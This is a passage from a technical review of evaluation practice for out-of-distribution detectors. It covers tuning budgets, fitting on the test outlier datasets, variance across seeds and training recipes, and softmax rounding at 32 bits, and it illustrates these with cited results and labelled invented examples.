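Cattelan and Silva's results show how much a poor default can matter. Their score was inspired by normalising logits during training, which uses $p = 2$. With that value, the score's average gain over MSP across the 84 classifiers is 0.015, compared with 0.069 after tuning. A competitor who used $p = 2$ would have reported less than a quarter of the score's benefit.

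Tuning a baseline for the wrong metric has a similar effect. MSP with a temperature gains 0.037 on average when the temperature is tuned for likelihood and 0.058 when it is tuned for AURC. Cattelan and Silva also retuned for AURC every other method in their comparison that was designed to produce accurate probabilities.

### A fair budget and what to report

A fair comparison tunes every method on the same validation images with the same metric, and repeats the search for each classifier. The number of settings can differ between methods, since a method with one on-off option can't use 42 settings, and cutting GEN's grid to two might miss its good values. It is more sensible to widen or refine each method's grid until its validation result stops improving, within a common limit on computing time. Each grid should contain the method's published default and, where one exists, the setting that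 turns the method into its baseline.

The tuning budget also includes the size of the validation set. The two $p$-norm scores performed almost equally well when tuned on 5,000 images, but one was clearly better when they were tuned on 500, so a user with few labelled images needs a comparison at the smaller size.

For each method, a paper should report the grid, the images used for tuning, the metric it optimized and the values it selected. Repeating the whole procedure with different random splits shows how much the result depends on which images were used for tuning. But this variation shouldn't be used to estimate the sampling error of the test. In the ten splits of Cattelan and Silva, any two test sets share about 90% of their images, so the small standard deviations across splits leave out most of the uncertainty about new images.

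A paper should also show how performance changes with the hyperparameter, since a user may have no suitable data for tuning. Cattelan and Silva report this for their $p$-norm score by fixing $p$ at the same value for all 84 classifiers:

| $p$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Tuned for each classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average gain over MSP | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.051 | 0.064 | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.067 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.069 |

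Any value of $p$ from 4 to 9 gives most of the benefit, while values below 3 give little. With only 1,000 tuning images, choosing $p$ separately for each classifier did no better than fixing it at 5 or 6. A user with a new ImageNet classifier could reasonably use either value without a search. But these values were identified as good defaults only after all 84 classifiers had been evaluated, so a comparison on the same classifiers couldn't present $p = 6$ as a setting that needed no tuning.

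## Whether tuned settings carry over to new kinds of outliers

A detector in use will encounter kinds of outliers that weren't available for tuning. For example, a hospital might tune on scans of other body parts and later receive scans that show a new type of implant. Tuning on one part of an OOD dataset and testing on the rest, as the ODIN and Mahalanobis papers did, doesn't test whether the settings work on new kinds of outliers.

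### OD-test

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a check with three datasets, called OD-test. One dataset supplies the ID images, a second supplies outliers for tuning, and a third supplies outliers for the test. The ID images might be handwritten digits, for example, with pictures of clothing for tuning and CIFAR-10 photographs for the test. The evaluator

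1. trains the classifier on the ID dataset
2. chooses the detector's hyperparameters and threshold to separate held-out ID images from the tuning outliers
3. measures the detector's accuracy on new ID images and the test outliers, weighted equally
4. repeats this for every suitable combination of datasets and averages the results.

Shafaei and colleagues ran 308 such combinations and compared them with 46 ordinary evaluations that used only two datasets. One of their detectors was a neural network trained directly to tell ID images from the tuning outliers. It was almost perfect in the two-dataset evaluations, but its accuracy averaged only 68% when the outliers came from a third dataset, where guessing would give 50%. When set to accept nearly all ID images, it caught only about 36% of the new outliers. The more freely a method could fit the tuning outliers, the more the two-dataset evaluation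 overstated its accuracy. ODIN did best overall, with an average accuracy below 80%.

Accuracy depends on the threshold as well as the score. For a simple score such as MSP, some of the drop in accuracy on new outliers may come from using a threshold that suited the tuning outliers, even if the score ranks the new ones just as well.

### How much of a gain survives a new dataset

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measure the loss in AUROC, which doesn't need a threshold. They split the ID images into halves $A$ and $B$, and each OOD dataset $t$ into halves $t_a$ and $t_b$. They then fit a score in two ways and test both on $B$ and $t_b$. The within protocol fits the score on $A$ and $t_a$, so it uses other images from the test dataset. The hold-out protocol fits it on $A$ and the first halves of all the other OOD datasets. If $\hat s_X$ is the score fitted on data $X$,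 the two results are

$$w(t) = \text{AUROC}\big(\hat s_{A\,\cup\, t_a} \mid B, t_b\big), \qquad h(t) = \text{AUROC}\big(\hat s_{A\,\cup\,\bigcup_{u\neq t} u_a} \mid B, t_b\big)$$

The inflation is the average of $w(t)-h(t)$ over the OOD datasets. Both protocols use the same test images, so the difference comes from which OOD data the score was fitted on.

They ran this on 11 public ImageNet classifiers with five OOD datasets, and on six CIFAR-100 architectures with six OOD datasets. Their reference is a score with nothing to tune, which they call VarRatio. For an image at squared Mahalanobis distance $d_c$ from the mean of class $c$, it is

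$$S(x) = \log \min_c d_c - \log \operatorname{Var}_c d_c$$

A higher score means an image is more likely to be OOD. The score is high when the image is far from every class mean and at a similar distance from each.

The other scores in the table have parameters to fit. The one-constant score is $\min_c d_c - \alpha \operatorname{Var}_c d_c$, where $\alpha$ is the constant. The 13 summary numbers include the nearest-class distance and the gap between the two largest logits. All results are AUROCs.

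| What the detector fits | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, held out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| One constant | 89.91% | 89.39% | 82.28% | 80.75% |
| 13 weights, one per summary number | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
| A neural network on the same 13 numbers | 93.37% | 89.84% | 87.62% | 79.77% |
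| A linear fit on the whole feature vector | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |

On ImageNet, the linear fit on features appears to improve on VarRatio by 9.8 points, but the gain falls to 2.5 points when the test dataset is held out. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.7 points becomes a loss of 6.1. The within and hold-out protocols differ even more in FPR95. The linear fit accepts 5.0% of ImageNet outliers under the within protocol and 35.3% under the hold-out protocol. For CIFAR-100, it accepts 26.2% and 79.8%, while VarRatio accepts 72.7%.

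Overfitting to individual images can't explain this, because both protocols test on new images. The number of parameters also explains little of it. With the 13 summary numbers as input, Lee and Kang increased the number of fitted parameters from 13 to about 540,000. The within AUROC on ImageNet rose from 92.1% to 93.4%, while the held-out AUROC fell from 90.2% to 89.8%.

### Recognizing a dataset instead of detecting outliers

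Lee and Kang attribute most of the inflation to fits that become tuned to detect a particular OOD dataset. For example, suppose the OOD images are photographs of plants whose features lie near those of the ID class "daisy". A fit that uses the distance from each class can lower the confidence of any image near "daisy". This helps detect new photographs from the same plant dataset, but not images of house numbers.

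To test this explanation, they fitted a linear score to the list of distances $d_1, \dots, d_C$, once in class order and once sorted by size. Both versions contain the same numbers, but the sorted one hides which class each distance belongs to, so the fit can't single out "daisy". The unsorted version had more inflation on all 17 networks:

| Distances | ImageNet, held out | ImageNet, inflation | CIFAR-100, held out | CIFAR-100, inflation |
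| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorted | 88.9% | 3.1 points | 80.0% | 6.8 points |
| Unsorted | 90.1% | 8.3 points | 76.1% | 16.8 points |

Low inflation doesn't guarantee a better detector. On ImageNet, the unsorted version has both more inflation and a higher held-out AUROC, although this order changes with details of the fitting. The held-out result is therefore a better basis than inflation for choosing between detectors.

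For linear scores, a formula gives the expected size of the loss. Let $\Delta_t$ be the vector from the mean of the ID features to the mean of OOD dataset $t$, scaled as in the Mahalanobis distance, and let $\theta_t$ be the angle between $\Delta_t$ and the average of the same vectors for the other OOD datasets. Let $d'$ be the gap between the mean ID and OOD scores, in standard deviations. Then

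$$d'_{\text{within}} - d'_{\text{hold-out}} = \lVert \Delta_t \rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

If all the OOD datasets lie in the same direction from the ID data, the cosine is 1 and the held-out AUROC equals the within AUROC. If $\Delta_t$ has length 2, the within AUROC is 0.92. The average cosine was 0.91 for inputs that hide the class, which at this length would give a held-out AUROC of 0.90, and 0.42 for inputs that reveal it, which would give 0.72. The formula assumes that ID and OOD features have the same covariance, but its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured AUROC losses on ImageNet.

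Fitting on more kinds of outliers reduces the problem. On CIFAR-100, the unsorted version's inflation fell from 25.9 points with one fitting dataset to 16.8 with five, and it was still falling. These benchmarks have too few datasets to show where it would level off.

Training the classifier itself on outliers has a similar limit. Li, Lu and colleagues found that it helped on most new-class datasets but not on MNIST, whose digits look very different from photographs.

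Some published gains from combining scores were also measured on the same OOD datasets used for tuning. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024) searched for good combinations of 28 scores, using half of each benchmark's OOD images to choose a combination and the other half to test it. On near-OOD data for ImageNet-200, the best single score had an AUROC of 83.8% and the best combination 88.3%. That test can't show how much of the 4.5-point gain would remain on a new dataset.

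Novello and colleagues also chose combinations using separate outlier data that OpenOOD provides for training. Many of these combinations reached a pair of near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs that no single score matched. This is better evidence that combining scores helps, but each search returned 9 to 18 combinations, and a user would still need to pick one without seeing the test results.

### Validation and test images from the same source

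Researchers usually choose a constant on one validation OOD set and use it for every test dataset, which is a milder practice than the within protocol. Lee and Kang tested this practice with OpenOOD's choice of validation datasets and found that it did not inflate AUROC. On ImageNet, the AUROC was 89.40% when the constant was chosen this way and 89.41% when it was chosen on the other test datasets. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 80.74% and 80.73%.

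They conclude that choosing one constant on a designated validation dataset is sound. But they note in their appendix that the validation datasets, OpenImage-O and TinyImageNet, also supply test images. The comparison therefore uses the within protocol on one dataset and the hold-out protocol on the other four or five.

For most of the test datasets, then, neither constant was chosen on images from the dataset being tested, so a difference near zero isn't surprising. The result suggests that OpenImage-O and TinyImageNet are about as good for choosing this constant as a mixture of other datasets. A single constant may still adapt to a dataset, since choosing it on the target dataset inflated the results by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100.

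Zhang and colleagues keep the validation and test classes separate, but the images in both sets are still similar in how they were collected, resized and compressed. If these similarities let tuning on some TinyImageNet classes raise a detector's score on the others by 1.5 points, its near-OOD average for CIFAR-100, half of which comes from TinyImageNet, would rise by about 0.8 points, enough to reorder closely matched methods.

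The bias could be much larger for a detector that fits many weights to the validation images. The simplest check is to recompute the averages without the dataset that supplied those images.

### Tuning with left-out classes

*Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, by Mondal, Xie and colleagues, is more critical of the usual practice. They tuned several detectors on different OpenOOD datasets. A detector's FPR95 on the same test data varied so much with the tuning dataset that the ranking of detectors could change.

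Their alternative makes outliers from the classifier's own training classes:

1. Leave out $M$ classes at random and train a new network, with the same architecture, on the rest.
2. Treat images from the left-out classes as outliers, and draw several tuning sets with equal numbers of ID and OOD images.
3. Repeat this with other random choices of classes, giving $N$ networks with $S$ tuning sets each.
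4. Find the detector parameters $\phi$ with the best average result over all of them:

$$\phi_M = \arg\max_\phi \; \frac{1}{NS}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{S} \text{AUROC}(\phi;\, \text{network } i,\, \text{tuning set } j)$$

5. Do the same for several values of $M$, then keep the one that does best on freshly drawn tuning sets.
6. Use the chosen parameters with the original classifier, which knows all the classes.

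The method assumes that parameters suited to the new networks also suit the original. Leaving out more classes makes the outliers more varied but the new networks less similar to the original.

Training the extra networks takes most of the compute. The experiments used 50 networks for CIFAR-10 (ten random choices for each of five values of $M$), 80 for CIFAR-100, and 30 per architecture for ImageNet-1K. The same networks can be reused for every detector being compared, but training 30 ImageNet classifiers to choose a single constant is hard to justify.

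Mondal and colleagues compared their method with two substitutes for OOD data that take less compute: images of Gaussian noise and adversarial images. They chose the strength of the noise or adversarial changes with a procedure like the one for $M$. The next table shows their CIFAR-100 AUROCs, averaged over six OOD datasets. VRA and PLF both reshape the classifier's features with piecewise linear functions.

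| Detector | Parameters | Gaussian noise | Adversarial images | Left-out classes | OpenOOD validation set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k-nearest neighbours | 1 | 81.5% | 81.5% | 81.6% | 81.7% |
| ReAct | 1 | 76.8% | 79.2% | 80.7% | 80.5% |
| ASH | 1 | 79.1% | 79.2% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| VRA | 3 | 68.7% | 79.1% | 80.8% | 81.1% |
| PLF | 7 | 67.6% | 80.1% | 80.9% | 80.7% |

PLF comes last when tuned on noise and second when tuned on left-out classes. The choice of tuning data matters less for the detectors with one parameter, although ReAct still loses almost four points when tuned on noise. On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, tuning on left-out classes gave PLF the best result on three of the five OOD datasets (this count is from the paper's table; all five are claimed in its text).

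The paper describes the results from left-out classes as generally comparable to those from OpenOOD's validation images. This is true for CIFAR-100 but overstates the similarity elsewhere. With PLF on ImageNet-1K, left-out classes did 1.3 points better on near-OOD data but 3.4 points worse on far-OOD data. The shared source can't explain all of the far-OOD deficit. OpenImage-O is one of three datasets in that average, so the scores on it would have to differ by ten points to produce the whole deficit. PLF already scored 91.0% on it with left-out classes, so a score ten points higher would exceed 100%.

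The rule for choosing $M$ also looks weak. Each value of $M$ comes with different networks and different outliers, so the best AUROC may come from the easiest task. On ImageNet-200, the options were 10, 20, 30 and 40 left-out classes. For ASH, k-nearest neighbours and PLF, the published results match those for 10 classes, which had the lowest or joint-lowest average test AUROC of the four. Another option would have added about 0.9 points for each detector.

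Lee and Kang tried using left-out classes to choose their own constant on CIFAR-100. The result was worse than VarRatio, which has no constant, and the chosen value changed by a factor of ten depending on which classes were randomly left out.

### Why the two papers reach different conclusions

Both papers find that detectors with more parameters to fit usually depend more on the tuning data. They disagree less than they seem to, because Lee and Kang defend choosing one constant on one validation dataset, while Mondal and colleagues also test detectors with three and seven parameters.

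But the number of parameters is only a rough guide to inflation. With 13 weights, inflation on ImageNet was 1.9 points for the summary numbers and 10.9 points for random directions in feature space. Tuning even one parameter can work badly if the outliers used for tuning are unsuitable. On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, the k-nearest-neighbour score averaged 71.4% when tuned on Gaussian noise and 82.6% when tuned on adversarial images or left-out classes. OpenOOD's validation images are real photographs of unfamiliar things, which may be why a constant chosen on them carries over fairly well to new outliers.

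The metric also matters, because Lee and Kang mainly report AUROC, while Mondal and colleagues found changes in ranking in FPR95. Tuning one constant on the target dataset instead of the other datasets improved AUROC on ImageNet by 0.5 points, but FPR95 by 2.0 points. In Lee and Kang's comparison of existing detectors, ViM and GEN had average FPR95s of 52.1% and 53.1%, so a 2-point shift could reverse their order.

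The papers also summarize the variation differently. A constant chosen on one dataset can do as well on average as a constant chosen on the others, even if some tuning datasets give much better constants than the rest. A user with a single tuning dataset needs to know the spread as well as the average.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

The hold-out protocol can serve as a routine test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, describe a similar procedure for classifiers that must work on data from a new source. For OOD detection, the evaluator

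1. groups together any OOD datasets that share a source, so that they are always left out together
2. sets aside ID images for tuning and others for the test
3. leaves out one group and chooses every setting on the remaining groups, giving each the same weight
4. freezes the settings and tests them on the group left out
5. repeats this for each group and reports every result, along with those of an untuned baseline.

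Equal weights prevent the largest dataset from dominating the choice. In Lee and Kang's ImageNet data, SSB-hard contains 56% of all the OOD images.

Here are invented AUROCs for a detector with three possible settings. For simplicity, assume the tuning and test images give the same values.

| Setting | Plants | Textures | Digits | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95% | 80% | 78% | 84.3% |
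| B | 88% | 90% | 84% | 87.3% |
| C | 84% | 86% | 93% | 87.7% |

Tuning separately on each dataset gives 95%, 90% and 93%, an average of 92.7%. If plants are left out of tuning, C has the best average on the other two datasets, textures and digits, and it scores 84% on plants. Leaving out textures also selects C, which scores 86% on them, and leaving out digits selects B, which scores 84%. These three scores average 84.7%, so tuning on each dataset inflates the average by 8 points. If B were the published default, using it without any tuning would have given an average of 87.3%.

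We can then tune the detector for actual use on all three datasets, which selects C. C's average of 87.7% on these datasets is optimistic because we used them to choose it. The 84.7% is a better guide to its performance on a new kind of outlier, though it may be slightly pessimistic because each choice in the test used only two datasets.

Requiring one setting for all the test datasets gives some protection against overfitting, even when a researcher has tuned on them. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that fitting several test domains at once is usually harder than fitting one.

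The reverse split, tuning on one outlier dataset and testing on all the others, suits a user who expects to have only one kind of outlier for tuning. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (2020) uses this split in two of its three settings, tuning on each outlier dataset in turn. This test is harder, and the differences between turns show how much the results depend on the tuning dataset.

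With either split, the number of outlier datasets limits the precision of the result. For the linear fit on ImageNet features, inflation ranged from 2.8 points on OpenImage-O to 15.1 on SSB-hard. Adding images from the same five datasets would make each figure more precise but would do little to help estimate the inflation on a sixth dataset.

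## Controlling the classifier, the random seed and numerical precision

Post-hoc scores are computed from a trained classifier, and training the same network again gives a different classifier. The random seed determines the network's initial weights and the order of the training images. Changing it usually has little effect on accuracy but can change detection results a lot.

### Ten networks with the same accuracy

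Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 92.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.27 points. They tested seven scores on each network and repeated the experiment with ten MobileNets (smaller image networks) trained on CIFAR-100 and eight BERT language networks trained to sort news articles by topic. For BERT, the OOD data were articles on a topic left out of training.

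The table gives the standard deviation of AUROC across seeds, in percentage points, for five of the scores.

| Score | ResNet, SVHN as OOD | ResNet, CIFAR-100 as OOD | MobileNet, SVHN as OOD | BERT, unseen topic as OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k-nearest neighbours | 14.89 | 7.68 | 7.63 | 5.21 |
| Mahalanobis | 6.29 | 6.84 | 7.08 | 2.57 |
| MSP | 1.09 | 0.42 | 4.21 | 11.79 |
| Maximum logit | 1.51 | 0.42 | 4.60 | 7.54 |
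| Energy | 1.52 | 0.42 | 4.75 | 7.54 |

In the first column, the nearest-neighbour score's best and worst AUROCs were 50 points apart. It ranked first of the seven scores on at least one network and last on at least one other.

These differences are much larger than the leads that decide published rankings. Szyc and colleagues list the best two methods in each of eight tests from the first version of OpenOOD, and the gaps between them run from 0.1 to 2.5 points. Suppose two researchers each train their own networks, one to measure score A and the other to measure score B. To see a gap of $\delta$ at two standard errors, each needs about

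$$n = \frac{4\,(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)}{\delta^2}$$

networks, where $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations across seeds. For the nearest-neighbour score and MSP in the first column, seeing a gap of 2.5 points would take about 143 networks each.

The 50-point range may be an extreme case. Nine AUROCs near 82% and one near 32% would give almost the same mean, standard deviation and range, so one bad run could explain most of the range. The networks were also unusual: with CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the nearest-neighbour score's AUROC averaged only 64% on them, compared with 86% to 89% on three other CIFAR-10 networks in the same paper. But in a separate experiment, Szyc and colleagues trained ten networks on different random splits of the CIFAR-10 images into training and test data. The standard deviation of the nearest-neighbour score's AUROC was 3.1 points with SVHN and 4.1 with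 CIFAR-100, both still larger than any of the eight leads.

### Why detection varies more than accuracy

Szyc and colleagues explain the difference by noting that classification depends only on the boundaries between classes, which hardly change when the network is retrained. Scores such as Mahalanobis and k-nearest neighbours depend on where the training features lie, which changes much more. The distribution of these features is also hard to estimate. Their ResNet has about 2,000 features, so the Mahalanobis score requires estimating a covariance matrix with about 2 million distinct entries from 50,000 images.

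This fits the ResNet results, where the logit scores were much steadier than the feature scores. It doesn't fit the results for BERT, where MSP varied most, or for MobileNet when the data split changed instead of the seed. In that MobileNet test, with CIFAR-10 as OOD data, the standard deviation was 7.8 points for MSP and 1.5 for the nearest-neighbour score. A more general reason is probably that training never uses OOD images, so it doesn't control where the network places them in either the features or the logits.

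Other properties that accuracy doesn't measure can be just as unstable. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studied how often a proof can guarantee that small changes to an input won't alter the prediction. Across ten seeds, this rate had a standard deviation of 28.8 points.

### Network code and stopping point

The name of an architecture doesn't fully specify the network. ResNet was designed for large photographs, and programmers adapt it to CIFAR's small images in different ways. Szyc and colleagues trained three public versions on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN as OOD data:

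| Version | Accuracy | Maximum logit, AUROC | k-nearest neighbours, AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 94.5% | 89.0% | 92.5% |
| 1 | 93.6% | 80.1% | 93.6% |
| 2 | 92.9% | 70.1% | 88.9% |

The maximum logit lost 19 points between the first and last rows while accuracy fell by 1.6. The nearest-neighbour score was the best of the seven on versions 0 and 1, but not on version 2.

With SVHN as OOD data, the ranking of the scores also depended on the epoch (pass through the training data) at which training stopped, and AUROC kept fluctuating after accuracy had levelled off.

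Picking a seed or an epoch by its OOD test results is tuning on the test data. If results across seeds are roughly normally distributed, the best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With the ResNet and SVHN, reporting the best run would add about 1.7 points to MSP and 9.7 to Mahalanobis.

### Fifty-six training recipes

Classifiers in use also differ in their training recipe, including data augmentation and training length. *One Model, Many Behaviors* tested 21 post-hoc scores on eight OOD datasets with 56 ResNet-50 networks, each trained on ImageNet with a different recipe.

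This study does not consistently support the common assumption among researchers that a more accurate classifier is better at OOD detection. The average AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76.2%, the level of the original ResNet-50 recipe, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level, AUROC fell slightly, with a correlation of −0.08. Most of the less accurate networks had been trained on adversarial images, so the rise may have more to do with that kind of training than with accuracy itself.

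Here are four recipes that beat the original on accuracy. The AUROC is an average over all 21 scores and all eight datasets.

| Recipe | What it does | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AugMix | distorts images at random | 77.63% | 89.7% |
| MixUp | blends pairs of images and their labels | 77.55% | 84.1% |
| CutMix | pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels | 78.62% | 79.7% |
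| TorchVision 2 | combines MixUp and CutMix with other techniques | 80.92% | 74.3% |

AugMix and MixUp have nearly the same accuracy but differ by more than five points in AUROC. The most accurate network of the four has the worst AUROC.

The recipe can also reverse a ranking. With iNaturalist as OOD data and the original recipe, ReAct had an FPR95 of 16.8%, compared with 30.6% for the maximum logit. With TorchVision 2, ReAct had 88.6% and the maximum logit 77.5%. The study uses OpenOOD's software, so these figures probably treat OOD as the positive class. ReAct caps large feature values, which works on ordinary networks because their feature values are more uneven for OOD images than for ID images. The newer recipes shrink the features and push many of them close to zero, which reduces this difference.

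In an analysis of variance, the type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, the interaction between network and score explained 21%, and the score by itself explained only 7%. But the study has just one network per recipe, so it can't separate the effect of the recipe from the effect of the seed, and some of the 21% may come from seeds.

The scores still differ in average rank across all 56 networks. SCALE, which rescales features, had the best average rank, 5.2 out of 21 (95% interval 4.1 to 6.2), compared with 11 for random ordering. Gram, which compares correlations between features with those seen in training, averaged 6.5. SCALE, ASH and ReAct did best or close to best on the original recipe, which researchers usually use to develop and test new scores. Leaderboards based on that recipe may therefore favour them.

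Gram was steadier, losing an average of 1.7 points when the recipe changed. However, its AUROC_f was 50.0%, no better than guessing, compared with 84.8% for MSP. Gram's score barely depends on whether the classifier is right, which helps it under the outlier label but makes it useless for detecting ordinary errors.

Results were similar on four vision transformers, with distance scores performing better than scores that reshape features. Four networks are too few to show whether the findings apply beyond ResNet-50.

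### Wrong labels in the training data

Benchmark classifiers are usually trained on carefully checked labels, but many classifiers used in practice are not. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested 20 post-hoc scores on 396 classifiers, some trained with clean labels and others with some wrong labels. When people had mislabelled 9% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the median AUROC fell by more than 5 points. Distance scores that use features were the most robust to wrong labels. Randomly assigned wrong labels generally did more damage than the same number of human mistakes, perhaps because human mistakes are concentrated on confusing images, so the network can stay confident about the rest.

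### When softmax rounds to 1

MSP can change with numerical precision, even when the network and images stay the same. Jaeger and colleagues noticed this when they stored logits in 16 bits instead of 32 to save disk space and MSP became much worse at ranking predictions. They then found that 32 bits, the usual setting, also caused errors.

The cause is easiest to see if we write MSP in terms of the predicted class's lead over each other class. If $m_j$ is the lead over class $j$, then

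$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{1+s}, \qquad s = \sum_{j \ne \text{predicted}} e^{-m_j}$$

A 32-bit number has about seven significant digits. If $s$ is below $2^{-24}$, or about 0.00000006, the computer rounds $1+s$ to exactly 1, and MSP also becomes exactly 1. With two classes, this happens when the lead exceeds $24 \ln 2$, or about 16.6. Two images with leads of 18 and 25 then get the same score, although the softmax probability of error is about a thousand times lower for the second.

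Jaeger and colleagues measured the effect on a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, which was right on 98.76% of test images:

| Precision | Lead that gives MSP = 1 with two classes | Predictions affected by rounding | AUROC_f | AURC × 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 bits | 7.6 | 92.2% | 69.30% | 7.61 |
| 32 bits | 16.6 | 81.8% | 85.85% | 3.48 |
| 64 bits | 36.7 | 1.9% | 94.90% | 0.95 |

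Rounding lowers AUROC_f by creating ties, which count as half. Let $a$ be the share of correct predictions that round to 1, $b$ the share of wrong ones, and $A$ the probability, at full precision, that a correct prediction from this group outscores a wrong one. Then

$$\text{loss in AUROC}_f = a\,b\,\big(A-\tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

If 80% of correct and 40% of wrong predictions round to 1, and $A$ is 0.9, the loss is $0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.4$, or 12.8 points. In the table, the loss from going from 64 to 32 bits is 9 points. If ties at 1 explain all of that loss, at least a fifth of the transformer's errors had an MSP of exactly 1, even if $A$ was at its maximum.

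Rounding does little harm if few of the rounded predictions are misclassifications. For a convolutional network trained on SVHN, 17% of predictions had rounding errors at 32 bits, but AUROC_f fell by only 0.06 points. Accurate, very confident networks are most at risk from rounding.

The maximum logit and Mahalanobis scores don't use softmax, so they avoid its precision problem and have an unfair advantage over MSP at 32 bits. On CIFAR-10, the transformer's AURC (times 1,000) with the Mahalanobis score was 1.48, which is better than MSP's 3.48 at 32 bits but worse than its 0.95 at 64 bits. On BREEDS, the maximum logit score's AURC was 3.49, also better than MSP at 32 bits (4.56) but worse than MSP at 64 bits (1.89).

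The simplest remedy is to convert the logits to 64 bits before the softmax. Converting the probabilities afterwards can't recover differences already lost to rounding. Another option is to use $-\log s$ as the score, where $s$ sums only over the classes other than the predicted one. This score ranks predictions in the same order as MSP and stays accurate at 32 bits.

Jaeger and colleagues also suggest dividing the logits by a temperature first. A temperature of 2 reduces a lead of 25 to 12.5, which is small enough for 32-bit precision to distinguish the MSP from 1. With more than two classes, however, a temperature can change how the predictions rank by confidence, so the result is no longer plain MSP. To check existing results for the fault, an evaluator can count the test predictions with an MSP of exactly 1.

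### How often five runs pick the wrong winner

Many papers average a few training runs and rank methods by the mean. Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022), in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested how reliable this is. They randomly split a dataset's classes into known and unknown, trained a ResNet-18 on the known classes and tested whether each method could detect the unknown ones. After 1,000 such runs for each of five methods, they drew five results per method, noted which method had the highest mean, and repeated the draw 10,000 times.

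ODIN usually had the best chance of ranking first, but temperature scaling and OpenMax, which adds an "other" class after training, often ranked first too. On TinyImageNet, when measured by AUPR with OOD as the positive class, all five methods, including plain MSP, ranked first more than 15% of the time. In a significance test on AUROC, five runs or fewer were enough to separate only six pairs of methods across all the datasets, and for some pairs even 1,000 runs weren't enough.

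That test treats the two methods' results as unrelated. Post-hoc scores allow a more sensitive comparison, because an evaluator can compute both on the same networks and examine the difference on each one. In the ResNet experiment by Szyc and colleagues, with CIFAR-100 as OOD data, energy averaged 87.77% and the maximum logit 87.74%, each with a standard deviation of 0.42 points. An unpaired comparison would make them look identical, but energy ranked above the maximum logit on all ten networks, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if each were equally likely to rank higher. The difference is real, but 0.03 points is too small to matter.

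### Seeds and test images as separate sources of error

Suppose we test scores A and B on five networks that differ only in their seeds. Here are some invented AUROCs:

| Network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 91% | 85% | 93% | 88% | 83% | 88% | 4.1 points |
| B | 89% | 84% | 90% | 87% | 80% | 86% | 4.1 points |
| A minus B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 points | 1.0 point |

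If A and B came from separate sets of networks, the standard error of the 2-point gap would be 2.6 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. On the same networks, the standard error is $1.0/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45 points. A 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.8 to 3.2 points.

This interval covers new seeds but not new test images, because all five networks saw the same ones. If those images happen to suit A, training more networks won't reveal it. Suppose we resample the test images many times, average the gap over the five networks each time, and find that the average varies with a standard deviation of 0.60 points. The two sources of error combine as

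$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{seeds}}^2 + \text{SE}_{\text{images}}^2}$$

| Design | Error from seeds | Error from images | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 networks | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 20 networks | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 5 networks, four times as many images | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.54 |

The combined error is slightly too high because the differences between networks already include some noise from the test images. In this example, adding images helps more than adding networks.

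In published experiments, changing the seed often causes more variation than resampling the test data. Szyc and colleagues drew 10,000 OOD images at random 100 times and tested the same network on each draw. The standard deviation of AUROC was between 0.11 and 0.27 points across draws, compared with 0.35 to 14.89 points across seeds. They kept the ID images fixed, so the figures for draws leave out part of the error from test images. *The FID Lottery* (2026) found that retraining an image generator changed a standard measure of its quality 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from it did. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuned language models, variation between training runs was about twice the usual sampling error.

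Three seeds are rarely enough for a reliable comparison. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compared two versions of an image recogniser on three paired seeds and found a mean accuracy difference of 0.10 points, with a 95% interval from −0.62 to 0.82. Averaging over several datasets can reduce the noise. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that a detector's standard deviation across seeds fell from 0.10 on one dataset to 0.05 when averaged over three.

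### Ranking many scores at once

Traub and colleagues ranked their 13 scores on 500 bootstrap resamples of the test set. In each resample, they averaged each score's metric over the trained networks (five for most datasets) and ranked the scores by that average. They then averaged each score's ranks across the resamples. Ranking within each resample shows how often two scores swap places, which a table of means can't show.

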